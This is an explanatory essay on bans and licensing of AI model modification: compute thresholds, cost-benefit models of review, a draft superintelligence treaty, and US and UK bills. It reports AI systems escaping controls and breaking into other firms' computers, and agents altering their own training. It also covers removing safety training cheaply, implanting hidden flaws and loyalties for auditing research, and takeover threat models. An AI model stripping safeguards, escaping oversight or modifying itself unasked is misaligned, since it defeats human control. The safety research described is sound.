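# Bans on modifying AI systems and their cost to useful research

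## What it means to modify an AI system, and how a ban can go wrong

A ban on modifying AI systems prohibits people from retraining, altering or extending an existing AI system. Governments have passed or proposed such bans, and AI companies have imposed some on themselves. The bans are meant to prevent changes that would make a system dangerous, but a ban broad enough to cover those changes can also stop a hospital from adapting a model to its own patients, or a laboratory from checking whether a safety test works. Biologists faced the same problem earlier, when work on recombinant DNA and on viruses was halted.

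Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does. During training, the model makes an error on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system that a customer uses, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

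Laws often leave the boundary between an AI model and an AI system unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from academic papers and from more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It proposes that the model consists of the trained weights and their architecture, and that everything around them belongs to the system. This boundary can determine who is responsible for a change. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene output, it held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because their additions had led the model to produce it.

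### Ways of changing a model

Developers first build a general-purpose model in one very large training run, called pre-training, which can use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. All the training that follows is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiology images, usually for a narrower purpose. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and prefix tuning leave the original weights fixed. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights beside them, while prefix tuning trains extra vectors that feed into each layer of the network.

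In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples. A scoring procedure rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automated check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

Since weights are numbers, a developer can also change them by arithmetic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one set of extra weights to give a model a hidden flaw and a second set to stop it from disclosing the flaw, then added the two together. Others average the weights of several models. A developer can also enlarge a finished model with new parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) and continue training it. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that such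 expansion saves 20 to 76% of the computation.

Some changes to an AI system leave the model itself unchanged. A company can write new standing instructions, connect a search engine, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through a task in steps. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts all of these as modifications, with good reason. It cites work by Davidson and colleagues, who estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as each of a range of cheap enhancements, including fine-tuning and scaffolding. Matching most of the enhancements would have taken more than five times the original amount, and matching many would have taken more than twenty times. A ban that covers only changes to a model's weights would miss much of this improvement.

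The last kind of change comes from the AI itself. An AI agent, a model equipped with tools to pursue a goal, can write software, including the code that trains models. It can select the training data, rewrite the scoring procedure or start a fine-tuning run on text that it generated. These are the same techniques as above, but a person may not have decided on the particular change, so a rule addressed to "whoever modifies the model" has to cover the company that gave the agent access to the training code.

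### Why people do it, and why regulators worry

Commercial models usually run on the seller's computers, so a hospital that uses one must send patient data outside. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) fine-tuned eight models small enough to run inside a hospital, using emergency cases from a set of 2,083. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters assigned the correct level of urgency to 53.6% of test patients before fine-tuning and 62.6% after fine-tuning with LoRA. Prefix tuning alone raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy on urgency from 29.4% to 54.6% without changing any of its original weights. The best small model reached 66.0% on urgency, compared with 62.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model used unmodified. The commercial model was more accurate on diagnosis, at 74.4% to 68.8%. The study used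 records from a single database and did not test the models on live patients.

Developers also modify models to repair them after release and to keep them current without repeating pre-training. Safety researchers modify models to learn how faults arise. To test auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 altered models with 14 kinds of implanted flaw, including flattery and a secret political loyalty. The models are useful because auditors can measure how well a tool works only when someone already knows which flaw it should find.

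Regulators worry that a modification will add dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards. Weakening safeguards takes very little effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples and less than $0.20. They did this to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that limits on releasing weights leave the deeper weakness in place. That is true, but a company can monitor its fine-tuning service and shut it down. Downloaded weights spread irreversibly, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, and their users can alter them however they like.

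Modifying a model can also cause harm that nobody intended. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the intended task before the bad behaviour appeared, so stopping the training early kept the skill and avoided the bad behaviour. A rule about how people fine-tune models would address this problem without losing the skill, as a ban would.

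Another side effect appears in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which describes retraining open-weight Qwen models for legal and tax work. When developers changed only the values of the larger Qwen model, its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, but its score under adversarial safety testing fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. The full retraining, which produced the model called Thomson, kept most of the safety score (93.4%) and raised neutrality to 97.3%. The safety loss was therefore avoidable, but developers had to run the tests to know about it.

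The damage modified models have done is harder to estimate. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, possibly because it is difficult to prove that a modification, rather than the original model, caused a harm. They think it plausible that modified image generators produced some of the fake pornography circulating at the time.

### Kinds of prohibition

A blanket ban forbids a whole class of activity without examining individual cases. It is easy to administer and understand, but by design it blocks useful activity along with harmful activity. A moratorium is a ban meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met, such as the development of a reliable safety test. If meeting the condition depends on research that the moratorium forbids, the moratorium becomes permanent.

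Under a licensing regime, an activity is forbidden until an authority approves it, case by case. The results depend on how well the authority can tell harmful proposals from harmless ones, and how long it takes. A duty to notify is weaker, because people may go ahead without approval but must tell the authority. In August 2025, for instance, the European Commission (2025) expected companies already training the most powerful class of models for the EU market to notify it within two weeks. Notification doesn't stop an activity by itself, but it helps the authority decide what to examine. Any of these rules can include a research exemption, which frees some or all research from the rule.

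A legislator must also choose whom to regulate. Williams and colleagues distinguish the upstream developer, who built the model, from downstream developers, who modify it. Downstream developers number in the thousands and range from individuals to multinational companies, so rules that apply directly to them are hard to enforce and burden the smallest most. Rules for upstream developers apply to far fewer firms, but a firm held responsible for other people's modifications may forbid more of them than necessary. Williams and colleagues expect upstream rules to be needed, and would add downstream rules only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

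### Training compute and four sample trials

Many rules sort modifications by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual estimate for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains that processing the token takes about 2 of these operations, and working out how to correct the weights takes about 4 more. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations (FLOP).

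Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows the common practice of counting only the active ones when estimating compute. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must first write its answers, and a reference copy must often process them too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one extra forward pass for each of these steps, which raises the factor from 6 to about 10.

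Four invented experiments, the sample trials, make it possible to see what a given rule would block.

| Trial | Modification | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hospital fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own records | 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP |
| 2 | A safety laboratory trains a known flaw into a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1 billion tokens, to test whether auditors can detect it | 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
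| 3 | A university group trains an open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of chemistry | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 4 | A company runs reinforcement learning on its frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time | 5 × 10^24 FLOP (assumed) |

Trial 4 is about a million times as large as trial 1. The hospital's run is tiny by any standard: Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size as the hospital's, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train in the first place, some 350,000 times as much. Trials 1 and 2 follow the work of Zhang and of Sheshadri and their colleagues, with more data. Trial 3 has a larger relative in Thomson, whose retraining took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The final run cost under $450,000, which at the same price per operation would put trial 3 near $110,000, within reach of a well-funded university group. (The whole Thomson project, with staff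 and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million.)

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before the work begins. The EU uses it to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The threshold is one third of the original model's compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The draft treaty on a world AI council also sets limits in FLOP. Compute is a rough measure of danger, though. Training on the ten examples that undid a model's safeguards took almost no compute, and trial 2, which makes a model worse on purpose, uses less than a hundredth of the compute of trial 3.

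### The two errors

A rule on modifications can fail by blocking a useful trial or by allowing a harmful one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

Suppose researchers propose 100 trials, of which 95 would each bring a gain of 1 unit and 5 would each cause a loss of L units. Nobody can tell in advance which trials would cause a loss.

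- Allowing everything yields 95 − 5L.
- Banning everything yields 0.
- A review that catches four of the five harmful trials, and wrongly blocks a tenth of the good ones, yields 85.5 − L.

Review is better than permission when 85.5 − L is greater than 95 − 5L, which is when L exceeds about 2.4. It is better than a ban when L is below 85.5. So permission is best for small losses, a ban for very large ones, and review for the wide range between.

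| Loss per harmful trial (L) | Allow all | Ban all | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 75.5 |
| 50 | −155 | 0 | 35.5 |
| 100 | −405 | 0 | −14.5 |

A regulator who has no means of review can only choose between permission and a ban, and should switch to a ban at L = 19. For this regulator, a ban is the right decision when L is between 19 and 85.5, but it still forgoes what a competent reviewer would have saved, which is 66.5 at L = 19 and 35.5 at L = 50.

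Whether review is the best option depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes. Let f be the share of good trials that the reviewer wrongly blocks and m the share of harmful ones that the reviewer misses. Review is best when L is between 19f/(1 − m) and 19(1 − f)/m. If the reviewer decides by tossing a coin, f = m = 0.5 and both limits equal 19, so there is no range in which review is best. In general, review can be best only if f + m is less than 1.

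The invented reviewer's miss rate of m = 0.2 may be too optimistic for AI. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated investigator examine their altered models, with ten guesses at the hidden flaw in each run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool. A licensing authority that missed 42% of harmful trials would do better than a ban only up to L of about 41, half the earlier limit. The comparison is loose, since the investigator was a small model and the researchers made the flaws hard to find, but this is one of the few measurements of this kind of error. It was possible because a laboratory was free to carry out something like trial 2.

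Review also costs money and time. If each application costs c, the yield falls to 85.5 − L − 100c. At c = 0.1, the range of L in which review is the best option shrinks to between about 4.9 and 75.5, and above c = 0.665 review is never the best option. A fixed cost hurts small projects most. An application fee that a frontier company would hardly notice could exceed the whole budget of the hospital in trial 1.

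Irreversible harm raises L, sometimes beyond what anyone could estimate. If a trial ends with dangerous weights on the public internet, nobody can recall them, and the loss includes everything people later do with them. If L is 855, ten times the limit above, a review that still blocks a tenth of the good trials must miss fewer than one harmful trial in fifty to do better than a ban. Most blocked trials, by contrast, can go ahead later, which favours a temporary halt while better tests are being developed. But the delay also causes irreversible harm, for example to patients whom a hospital sorts wrongly in the meantime.

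What reviewers learn from trials, by contrast, favours review over a ban. Suppose the first hundred trials teach the reviewers enough to catch all five harmful ones in the next hundred. The two rounds then yield 171 − L, so review beats a ban for any L up to 171 instead of 85.5. A ban yields nothing in either round and teaches the reviewers nothing. It can even keep people from learning how large L is, because a ban without a research exemption would forbid malicious fine-tuning done as a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include its behaviour after such fine-tuning, and OpenAI ran this kind of test on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

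The calculation so far treats all 100 trials alike, as a blanket ban does. A regulator can do better by sorting them first. If 60 of the good trials are small adaptations like the hospital's, and none of the harmful ones are, exempting that group and reviewing the rest yields 91.5 − L, which is 6 more than reviewing everything. If the exempt group also includes one harmful trial, the yield is 91.5 − 1.8L, which is worse than reviewing everything when L exceeds 7.5.

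## A proposed world council with power to forbid AI training

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. The statement named nobody to judge whether these conditions had been met, or to stop a company that went ahead anyway. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the fullest proposal for who would do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

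Scher and three colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They released their draft treaty, which has 15 articles with notes on each, in November 2025 and published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. They find that risk unacceptable while nobody knows how to make an advanced AI pursue goals that are safe for people, a problem known as alignment. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, which could take decades.

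### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would act only by consensus, so either government could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would inspect data centres, track AI chips and keep the lists of approved techniques and restricted research. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term and could recall them.

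If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the size at which a computer cluster must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. In practice, this power serves to tighten limits, because security rarely requires loosening one quickly. To loosen a limit, the technical body must propose the change and neither government may veto it. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure. However, researchers remain bound by a needlessly strict limit for as long as either government wants to keep it.

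Other countries could join but would have no vote on amendments. They could recommend changes, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable.

### Limits on training

The draft allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, requires a licence for medium-sized runs and bans large ones. Before a medium-sized run starts, the developer's government must report it and give the technical body the training code and supervised access to the data. Inspectors representing the US and China must be present at the site, and both sides must approve the run in writing. Either side can demand changes. The inspectors also check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body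 can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities, and it can ask for a copy of the finished model.

The ban on training new models starts at 10^24 FLOP. Developers had passed that level before Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below the existing maximum.

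The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and Article II counts all training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. It does so because some existing models are already above the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of them, and many were open-weight, so no government could withdraw those. If further training counted as a new training run, a developer could add up to another 10^24 FLOP to one of these models. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using such models, and try to prevent only large modifications. Their definition also covers enlarging an old model and resuming its pre-training, which would otherwise be an easy way around the rule.

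Articles II and IV have no rule for adding up successive training runs, so a developer might make a large change in several steps, each below the limit. Article VIII restricts training methods designed to evade the limits, and this may include deliberate splitting. Article IV also does not cover improvements that involve no training, such as better instructions or scaffolding.

To enforce the limits, Article V requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to keep it at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips but may have to move small clusters to a larger data centre. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which would make it impractical to secretly train a new model above the limit. The post-training limit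 is easier to break, because 16 chips running at the same speed would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, provided the model fitted in their memory.

Monitoring would extend beyond AI companies, since the draft lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster. A climate laboratory with a supercomputer would therefore have to declare it. The technical body could restrict the speed, numerical precision or network connections of monitored chips to make cheating harder. It could also order AI hardware switched off if inspectors could not tell what it was doing. The draft allows lighter or more automated checks at sites that are sensitive or unlikely to be used for AI.

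### What happens to the sample trials

| Trial | Training compute | Result under Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hospital fine-tunes a small model | 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP | Free, at about 1/2,000 of the monitored limit |
| 2. Safety laboratory implants a flaw | 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP | Free, at about 1/24 of the monitored limit |
| 3. University trains a model on chemistry | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned unless exempted, at 11% above the post-training limit |
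| 4. Company trains its frontier model further | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned unless exempted, at 50 times the post-training limit |

The hospital's model would reach the monitored limit only after training on about 208 billion tokens, roughly 2,000 times as many as the hospital plans to use.

The university group could avoid the ban by cutting its data from 500 billion tokens to 450 billion, which would bring the run just under 10^23 FLOP. It would then need a licence, with American and Chinese inspectors on site and all its data open to supervised review. It could instead train a new chemistry model from scratch with up to 10^24 FLOP, also under a licence. The lower limit therefore applies to groups that build on an existing model, which is usually the cheaper way to get a good one. The treaty would also have banned retraining Thomson, the legal and tax model, because that run used more than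 four times the lower limit.

Article IV allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. An exemption can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that a run between 10^22 and 10^24 will get approval. But the technical body "may" grant exemptions and doesn't have to. Article IV sets no deadline for its decision, which the US or China can veto. The university group would have to persuade the Director-General to add chemistry to the list. The frontier company in trial 4 could get an exemption only if its run served an exempt purpose, such as a safety evaluation, rather than a better commercial product.

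### Restrictions on research

Article VIII restricts research itself, whatever its size. It covers four areas:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training a model across scattered computers, outside monitored sites, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
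- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body sorts work in these areas into controlled research, which people may do under monitoring, and prohibited research. Countries must also stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

Article VIII expressly permits and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. It therefore encourages research like the chemistry project in trial 3, but Article IV bans training runs of the project's planned size.

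The notes on Article VIII go further than the article itself. In them, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better ways of running finished models. It could also be extended to other approaches to AI, such as connectomics (the mapping of connections between nerve cells), if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The difference matters for useful research such as LoRA, an advance in training efficiency that made it cheap to adapt small models for emergency departments. Under the article's wording, the inventor of a similar technique could argue that the saving wasn't dramatic enough to be covered, but the wording of the notes would make that argument much harder.

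The safety laboratory in trial 2 seems to be allowed to go ahead, because it uses known training methods and makes a model worse on purpose. But while looking for an efficient way to remove an implanted flaw, it may find a better way to fine-tune models in general. This could count as restricted research, especially under the broader wording. Article IX requires each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries, so the laboratory might be free to run its experiment but not to publish the most useful result. Its staff could also be subject to monitoring, because they would be working in what Article IX calls an area adjacent to restricted research.

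### Why the authors want to restrict algorithms

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They want them anyway because better algorithms would make the compute limits obsolete. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a model needs C FLOP today, then after t years an equally capable one needs

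C / 3^t

A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, the level at which the ban begins, would take only 10^22 after about 4.2 years. Anyone could then train it without approval in about a week on 16 uninspected chips. To keep up, governments would have to lower the limits and monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including ordinary people's. The authors doubt this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

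Progress can also come in jumps. According to a study cited in the paper, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A jump like this could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments time to adjust. The last concern raised in the paper is that someone might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute from the start.

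The slowdown from a ban would depend on how many people obeyed it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years would become 42 years at 10% and about 420 years at 1%. Even 42 years would give alignment researchers a long time. The calculation assumes that the people who carried on were no more productive than those who stopped, and that AI systems did not take over their work.

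The evidence on how researchers find new algorithms supports both sides. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations needed fewer than 8 H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. That much compute is a tenth of the treaty's monitored limit, so compute limits alone would not have stopped this work. But Scher concedes that clusters of this size are effectively undetectable, so a ban on the research would depend largely on people's willingness to obey it.

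Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at small and large scale. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher concludes that serious violators would need more chips and would be easier to detect. The same evidence weakens the case for any restriction on research. If researchers need large training runs to find out which ideas work, a limit on compute already slows them down, and a separate ban on research contributes less than the 4.2-year calculation suggests. The ban would still stop work that needs little compute, including many of the methods that hospitals and universities use because they are cheap.

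### How inspectors would check

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas and to penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors from both countries would work inside selected organisations. Governments would also monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it. A version of Article IX on the website If Anyone Builds It, which shares its name with a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, extends this monitoring to researchers' "whereabouts". Scher and colleagues cite a gentler precedent, a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

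The number of people monitored would depend on how broadly governments applied the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring 5,000 people would resemble existing security checks on weapons scientists, while extending it to 70,000 would cover a large part of an academic field.

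Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to help most against secret projects. He suggests rewards similar to those of the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. His list also includes sting operations and lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not found lie detectors reliable for screening.

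He favours automatic review for organisations that declare themselves. An AI would read their code and report only signs of restricted work, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would also review training on monitored chips for new techniques, which would stop a secret project from using a large data centre to scale up techniques it had found on a small one. Other options would burden honest researchers more. They might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, use computers with monitoring software, or work in secure rooms without their own phones.

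Registration and review would work as a licensing regime for research. Scher acknowledges that it is inherently hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to, so reviewers would block some harmless research and allow some dangerous research, as licensing regimes usually do. He hopes automation would make review much faster than it is at the ethics boards that review medical studies.

### The costs and the replies

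Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. Existing models would remain available, but the world would miss out on the beneficial abilities that further improvements would bring. The United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the treaty's powers.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on where the danger begins. A 10% risk of extinction from further progress would outweigh almost any benefit from a single experiment, but that figure covers the whole course of AI development, of which trial 3 is a small part. Its training run uses about 1/27 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The proposal would still forbid it, because nobody knows how much further training makes an existing model dangerous, and the limit is meant to err on the low side. A low limit blocks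 projects like this one, which is why the exemptions matter so much. An exemption that took years, or that one government vetoed for unrelated diplomatic reasons, would leave the university group no better off than a blanket ban.

Scher and colleagues respond to concerns about surveillance by saying that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they argue, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. This is a good reply to someone who shares their forecast, but it is less reassuring to a researcher in a country that already persecutes its critics, where a treaty would give the government a new legal reason to watch and question scientists. Scher later named political repression and the suppression of legitimate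 research as major risks of the methods he had listed.

Safety research poses a harder problem. The treaty would end after alignment researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems and had agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Yet the authors also expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, which the treaty forbids anyone to build. Researchers could study the 50 to 100 existing large models, modify them within the limits, and perhaps get exemptions for safety evaluations. They could not test whether their methods still worked on a more capable model, so the moratorium could become permanent.

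AI companies hope to avoid this problem by having AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call that an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be misaligned or unable to solve alignment. Their alternative is a single, globally monitored development project that would proceed with great caution. They mention it among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, but the draft does not set it up. A treaty that created the project at the start, and defined what it could train and when, would offer a more credible way to end the restrictions.

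Enforcement is doubtful for political reasons as well as technical ones. The authors estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Article XII therefore allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, including those of countries that never joined. The authors regard this threat as essential to deterrence, but it adds a risk of war that any estimate of the treaty's benefits has to include.

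Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the will for such a treaty. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as Global News reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Smaller steps may be possible. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the existing US dialogue with China on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route that begins with such exchanges of information.

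The draft is also weaker now than when it was written, because it controls the training of new models but not the use of existing ones. It left use alone because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Its authors warned that once models could do so, governments would have to control their use too. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter stating that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. Scher's 2026 paper therefore considers screening everything that people type into AI models and everything the models produce, and allowing chips to run only approved models. Under such rules, even the hospital in trial 1 could have its work inspected if it used an AI assistant to write its training code.

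### The Sanders-Casar bill in the United States

National legislators have also proposed bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited recent cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls and broken into other companies' computers.

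The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. This licensing would have to comply with the US constitution. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution and loss of their charters, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

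Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, according to a summary issued with the announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The clause about modification is understandable, because without it a company could release a model just below the limit and leave its customers to modify it past that point.

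But the clause makes a model's legality depend on what other people could do to it. Since fine-tuning and scaffolding are cheap, a capable open-weight model stored unmodified on a university's computers might count as superintelligence. The university would also have trouble finding out whether it did, because the most direct way to learn whether someone can easily modify a model to match human performance is to try, and a successful test would create the forbidden system. "Match" and "a broad range" are also loose terms, and a strict reading could cover models that companies were already selling.

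The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition before introducing the bill. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and omits the phrase about modification. This definition would exclude far more existing models. Neither the earlier summary nor the release mentions an exemption for research.

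Both documents also leave "advanced AI" undefined. The pause would clearly stop the frontier company in trial 4 and would probably not affect the hospital. The safety laboratory and the chemistry group could not be sure whether it applied to them, particularly if they started from a powerful open-weight model. The new department would also have to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems. This usually means training the model again, so the pause would need to allow at least this kind of modification.

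The pause would end once the department was working and had issued its rules, which Congress and the president could bring about or delay. Unlike the draft treaty, the pause does not depend on a scientific breakthrough. The bill had support from current employees of AI companies, but the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

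### The Sobel bill in the United Kingdom

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Out-Law noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined to support this bill but was considering narrower measures.

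Unlike the treaty, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets no limit on training compute. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. It restricts four "precursor skills" that an AI might exercise without meaningful human control: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as chemical weapons.

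Section 7 of the draft makes it a crime to intentionally work on superintelligence or to recklessly disregard the risk of creating it. Work designed to materially improve any precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. A person can be sentenced to up to life in prison, and a company can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court must also order the models and data involved to be forfeited and, unless investigators need them as evidence, destroyed.

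The draft has no research exemption. Someone charged with intentionally doing prohibited work cannot argue in defense that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was secondary to research for other purposes.

For the sample trials, the purpose of the training matters more than its size. The hospital would be in little danger, since sorting emergency patients improves none of the four skills. It might still have to follow precautions the home secretary would set for AI developers, including rules on training data and fine-tuning. The draft requires these precautions to be proportionate to the risk. The home secretary must also give parliament evidence that they restrict no more than the threat requires, a test that does not apply to the offence in Section 7.

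Whether the safety laboratory's work was legal would depend on the flaw it chose. Training a model to flatter its users would probably be legal. Section 7 would clearly cover malicious fine-tuning, in which testers make a model as good as they can at something like hacking to see what a criminal could achieve. In Britain, a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss could therefore lead to a life sentence.

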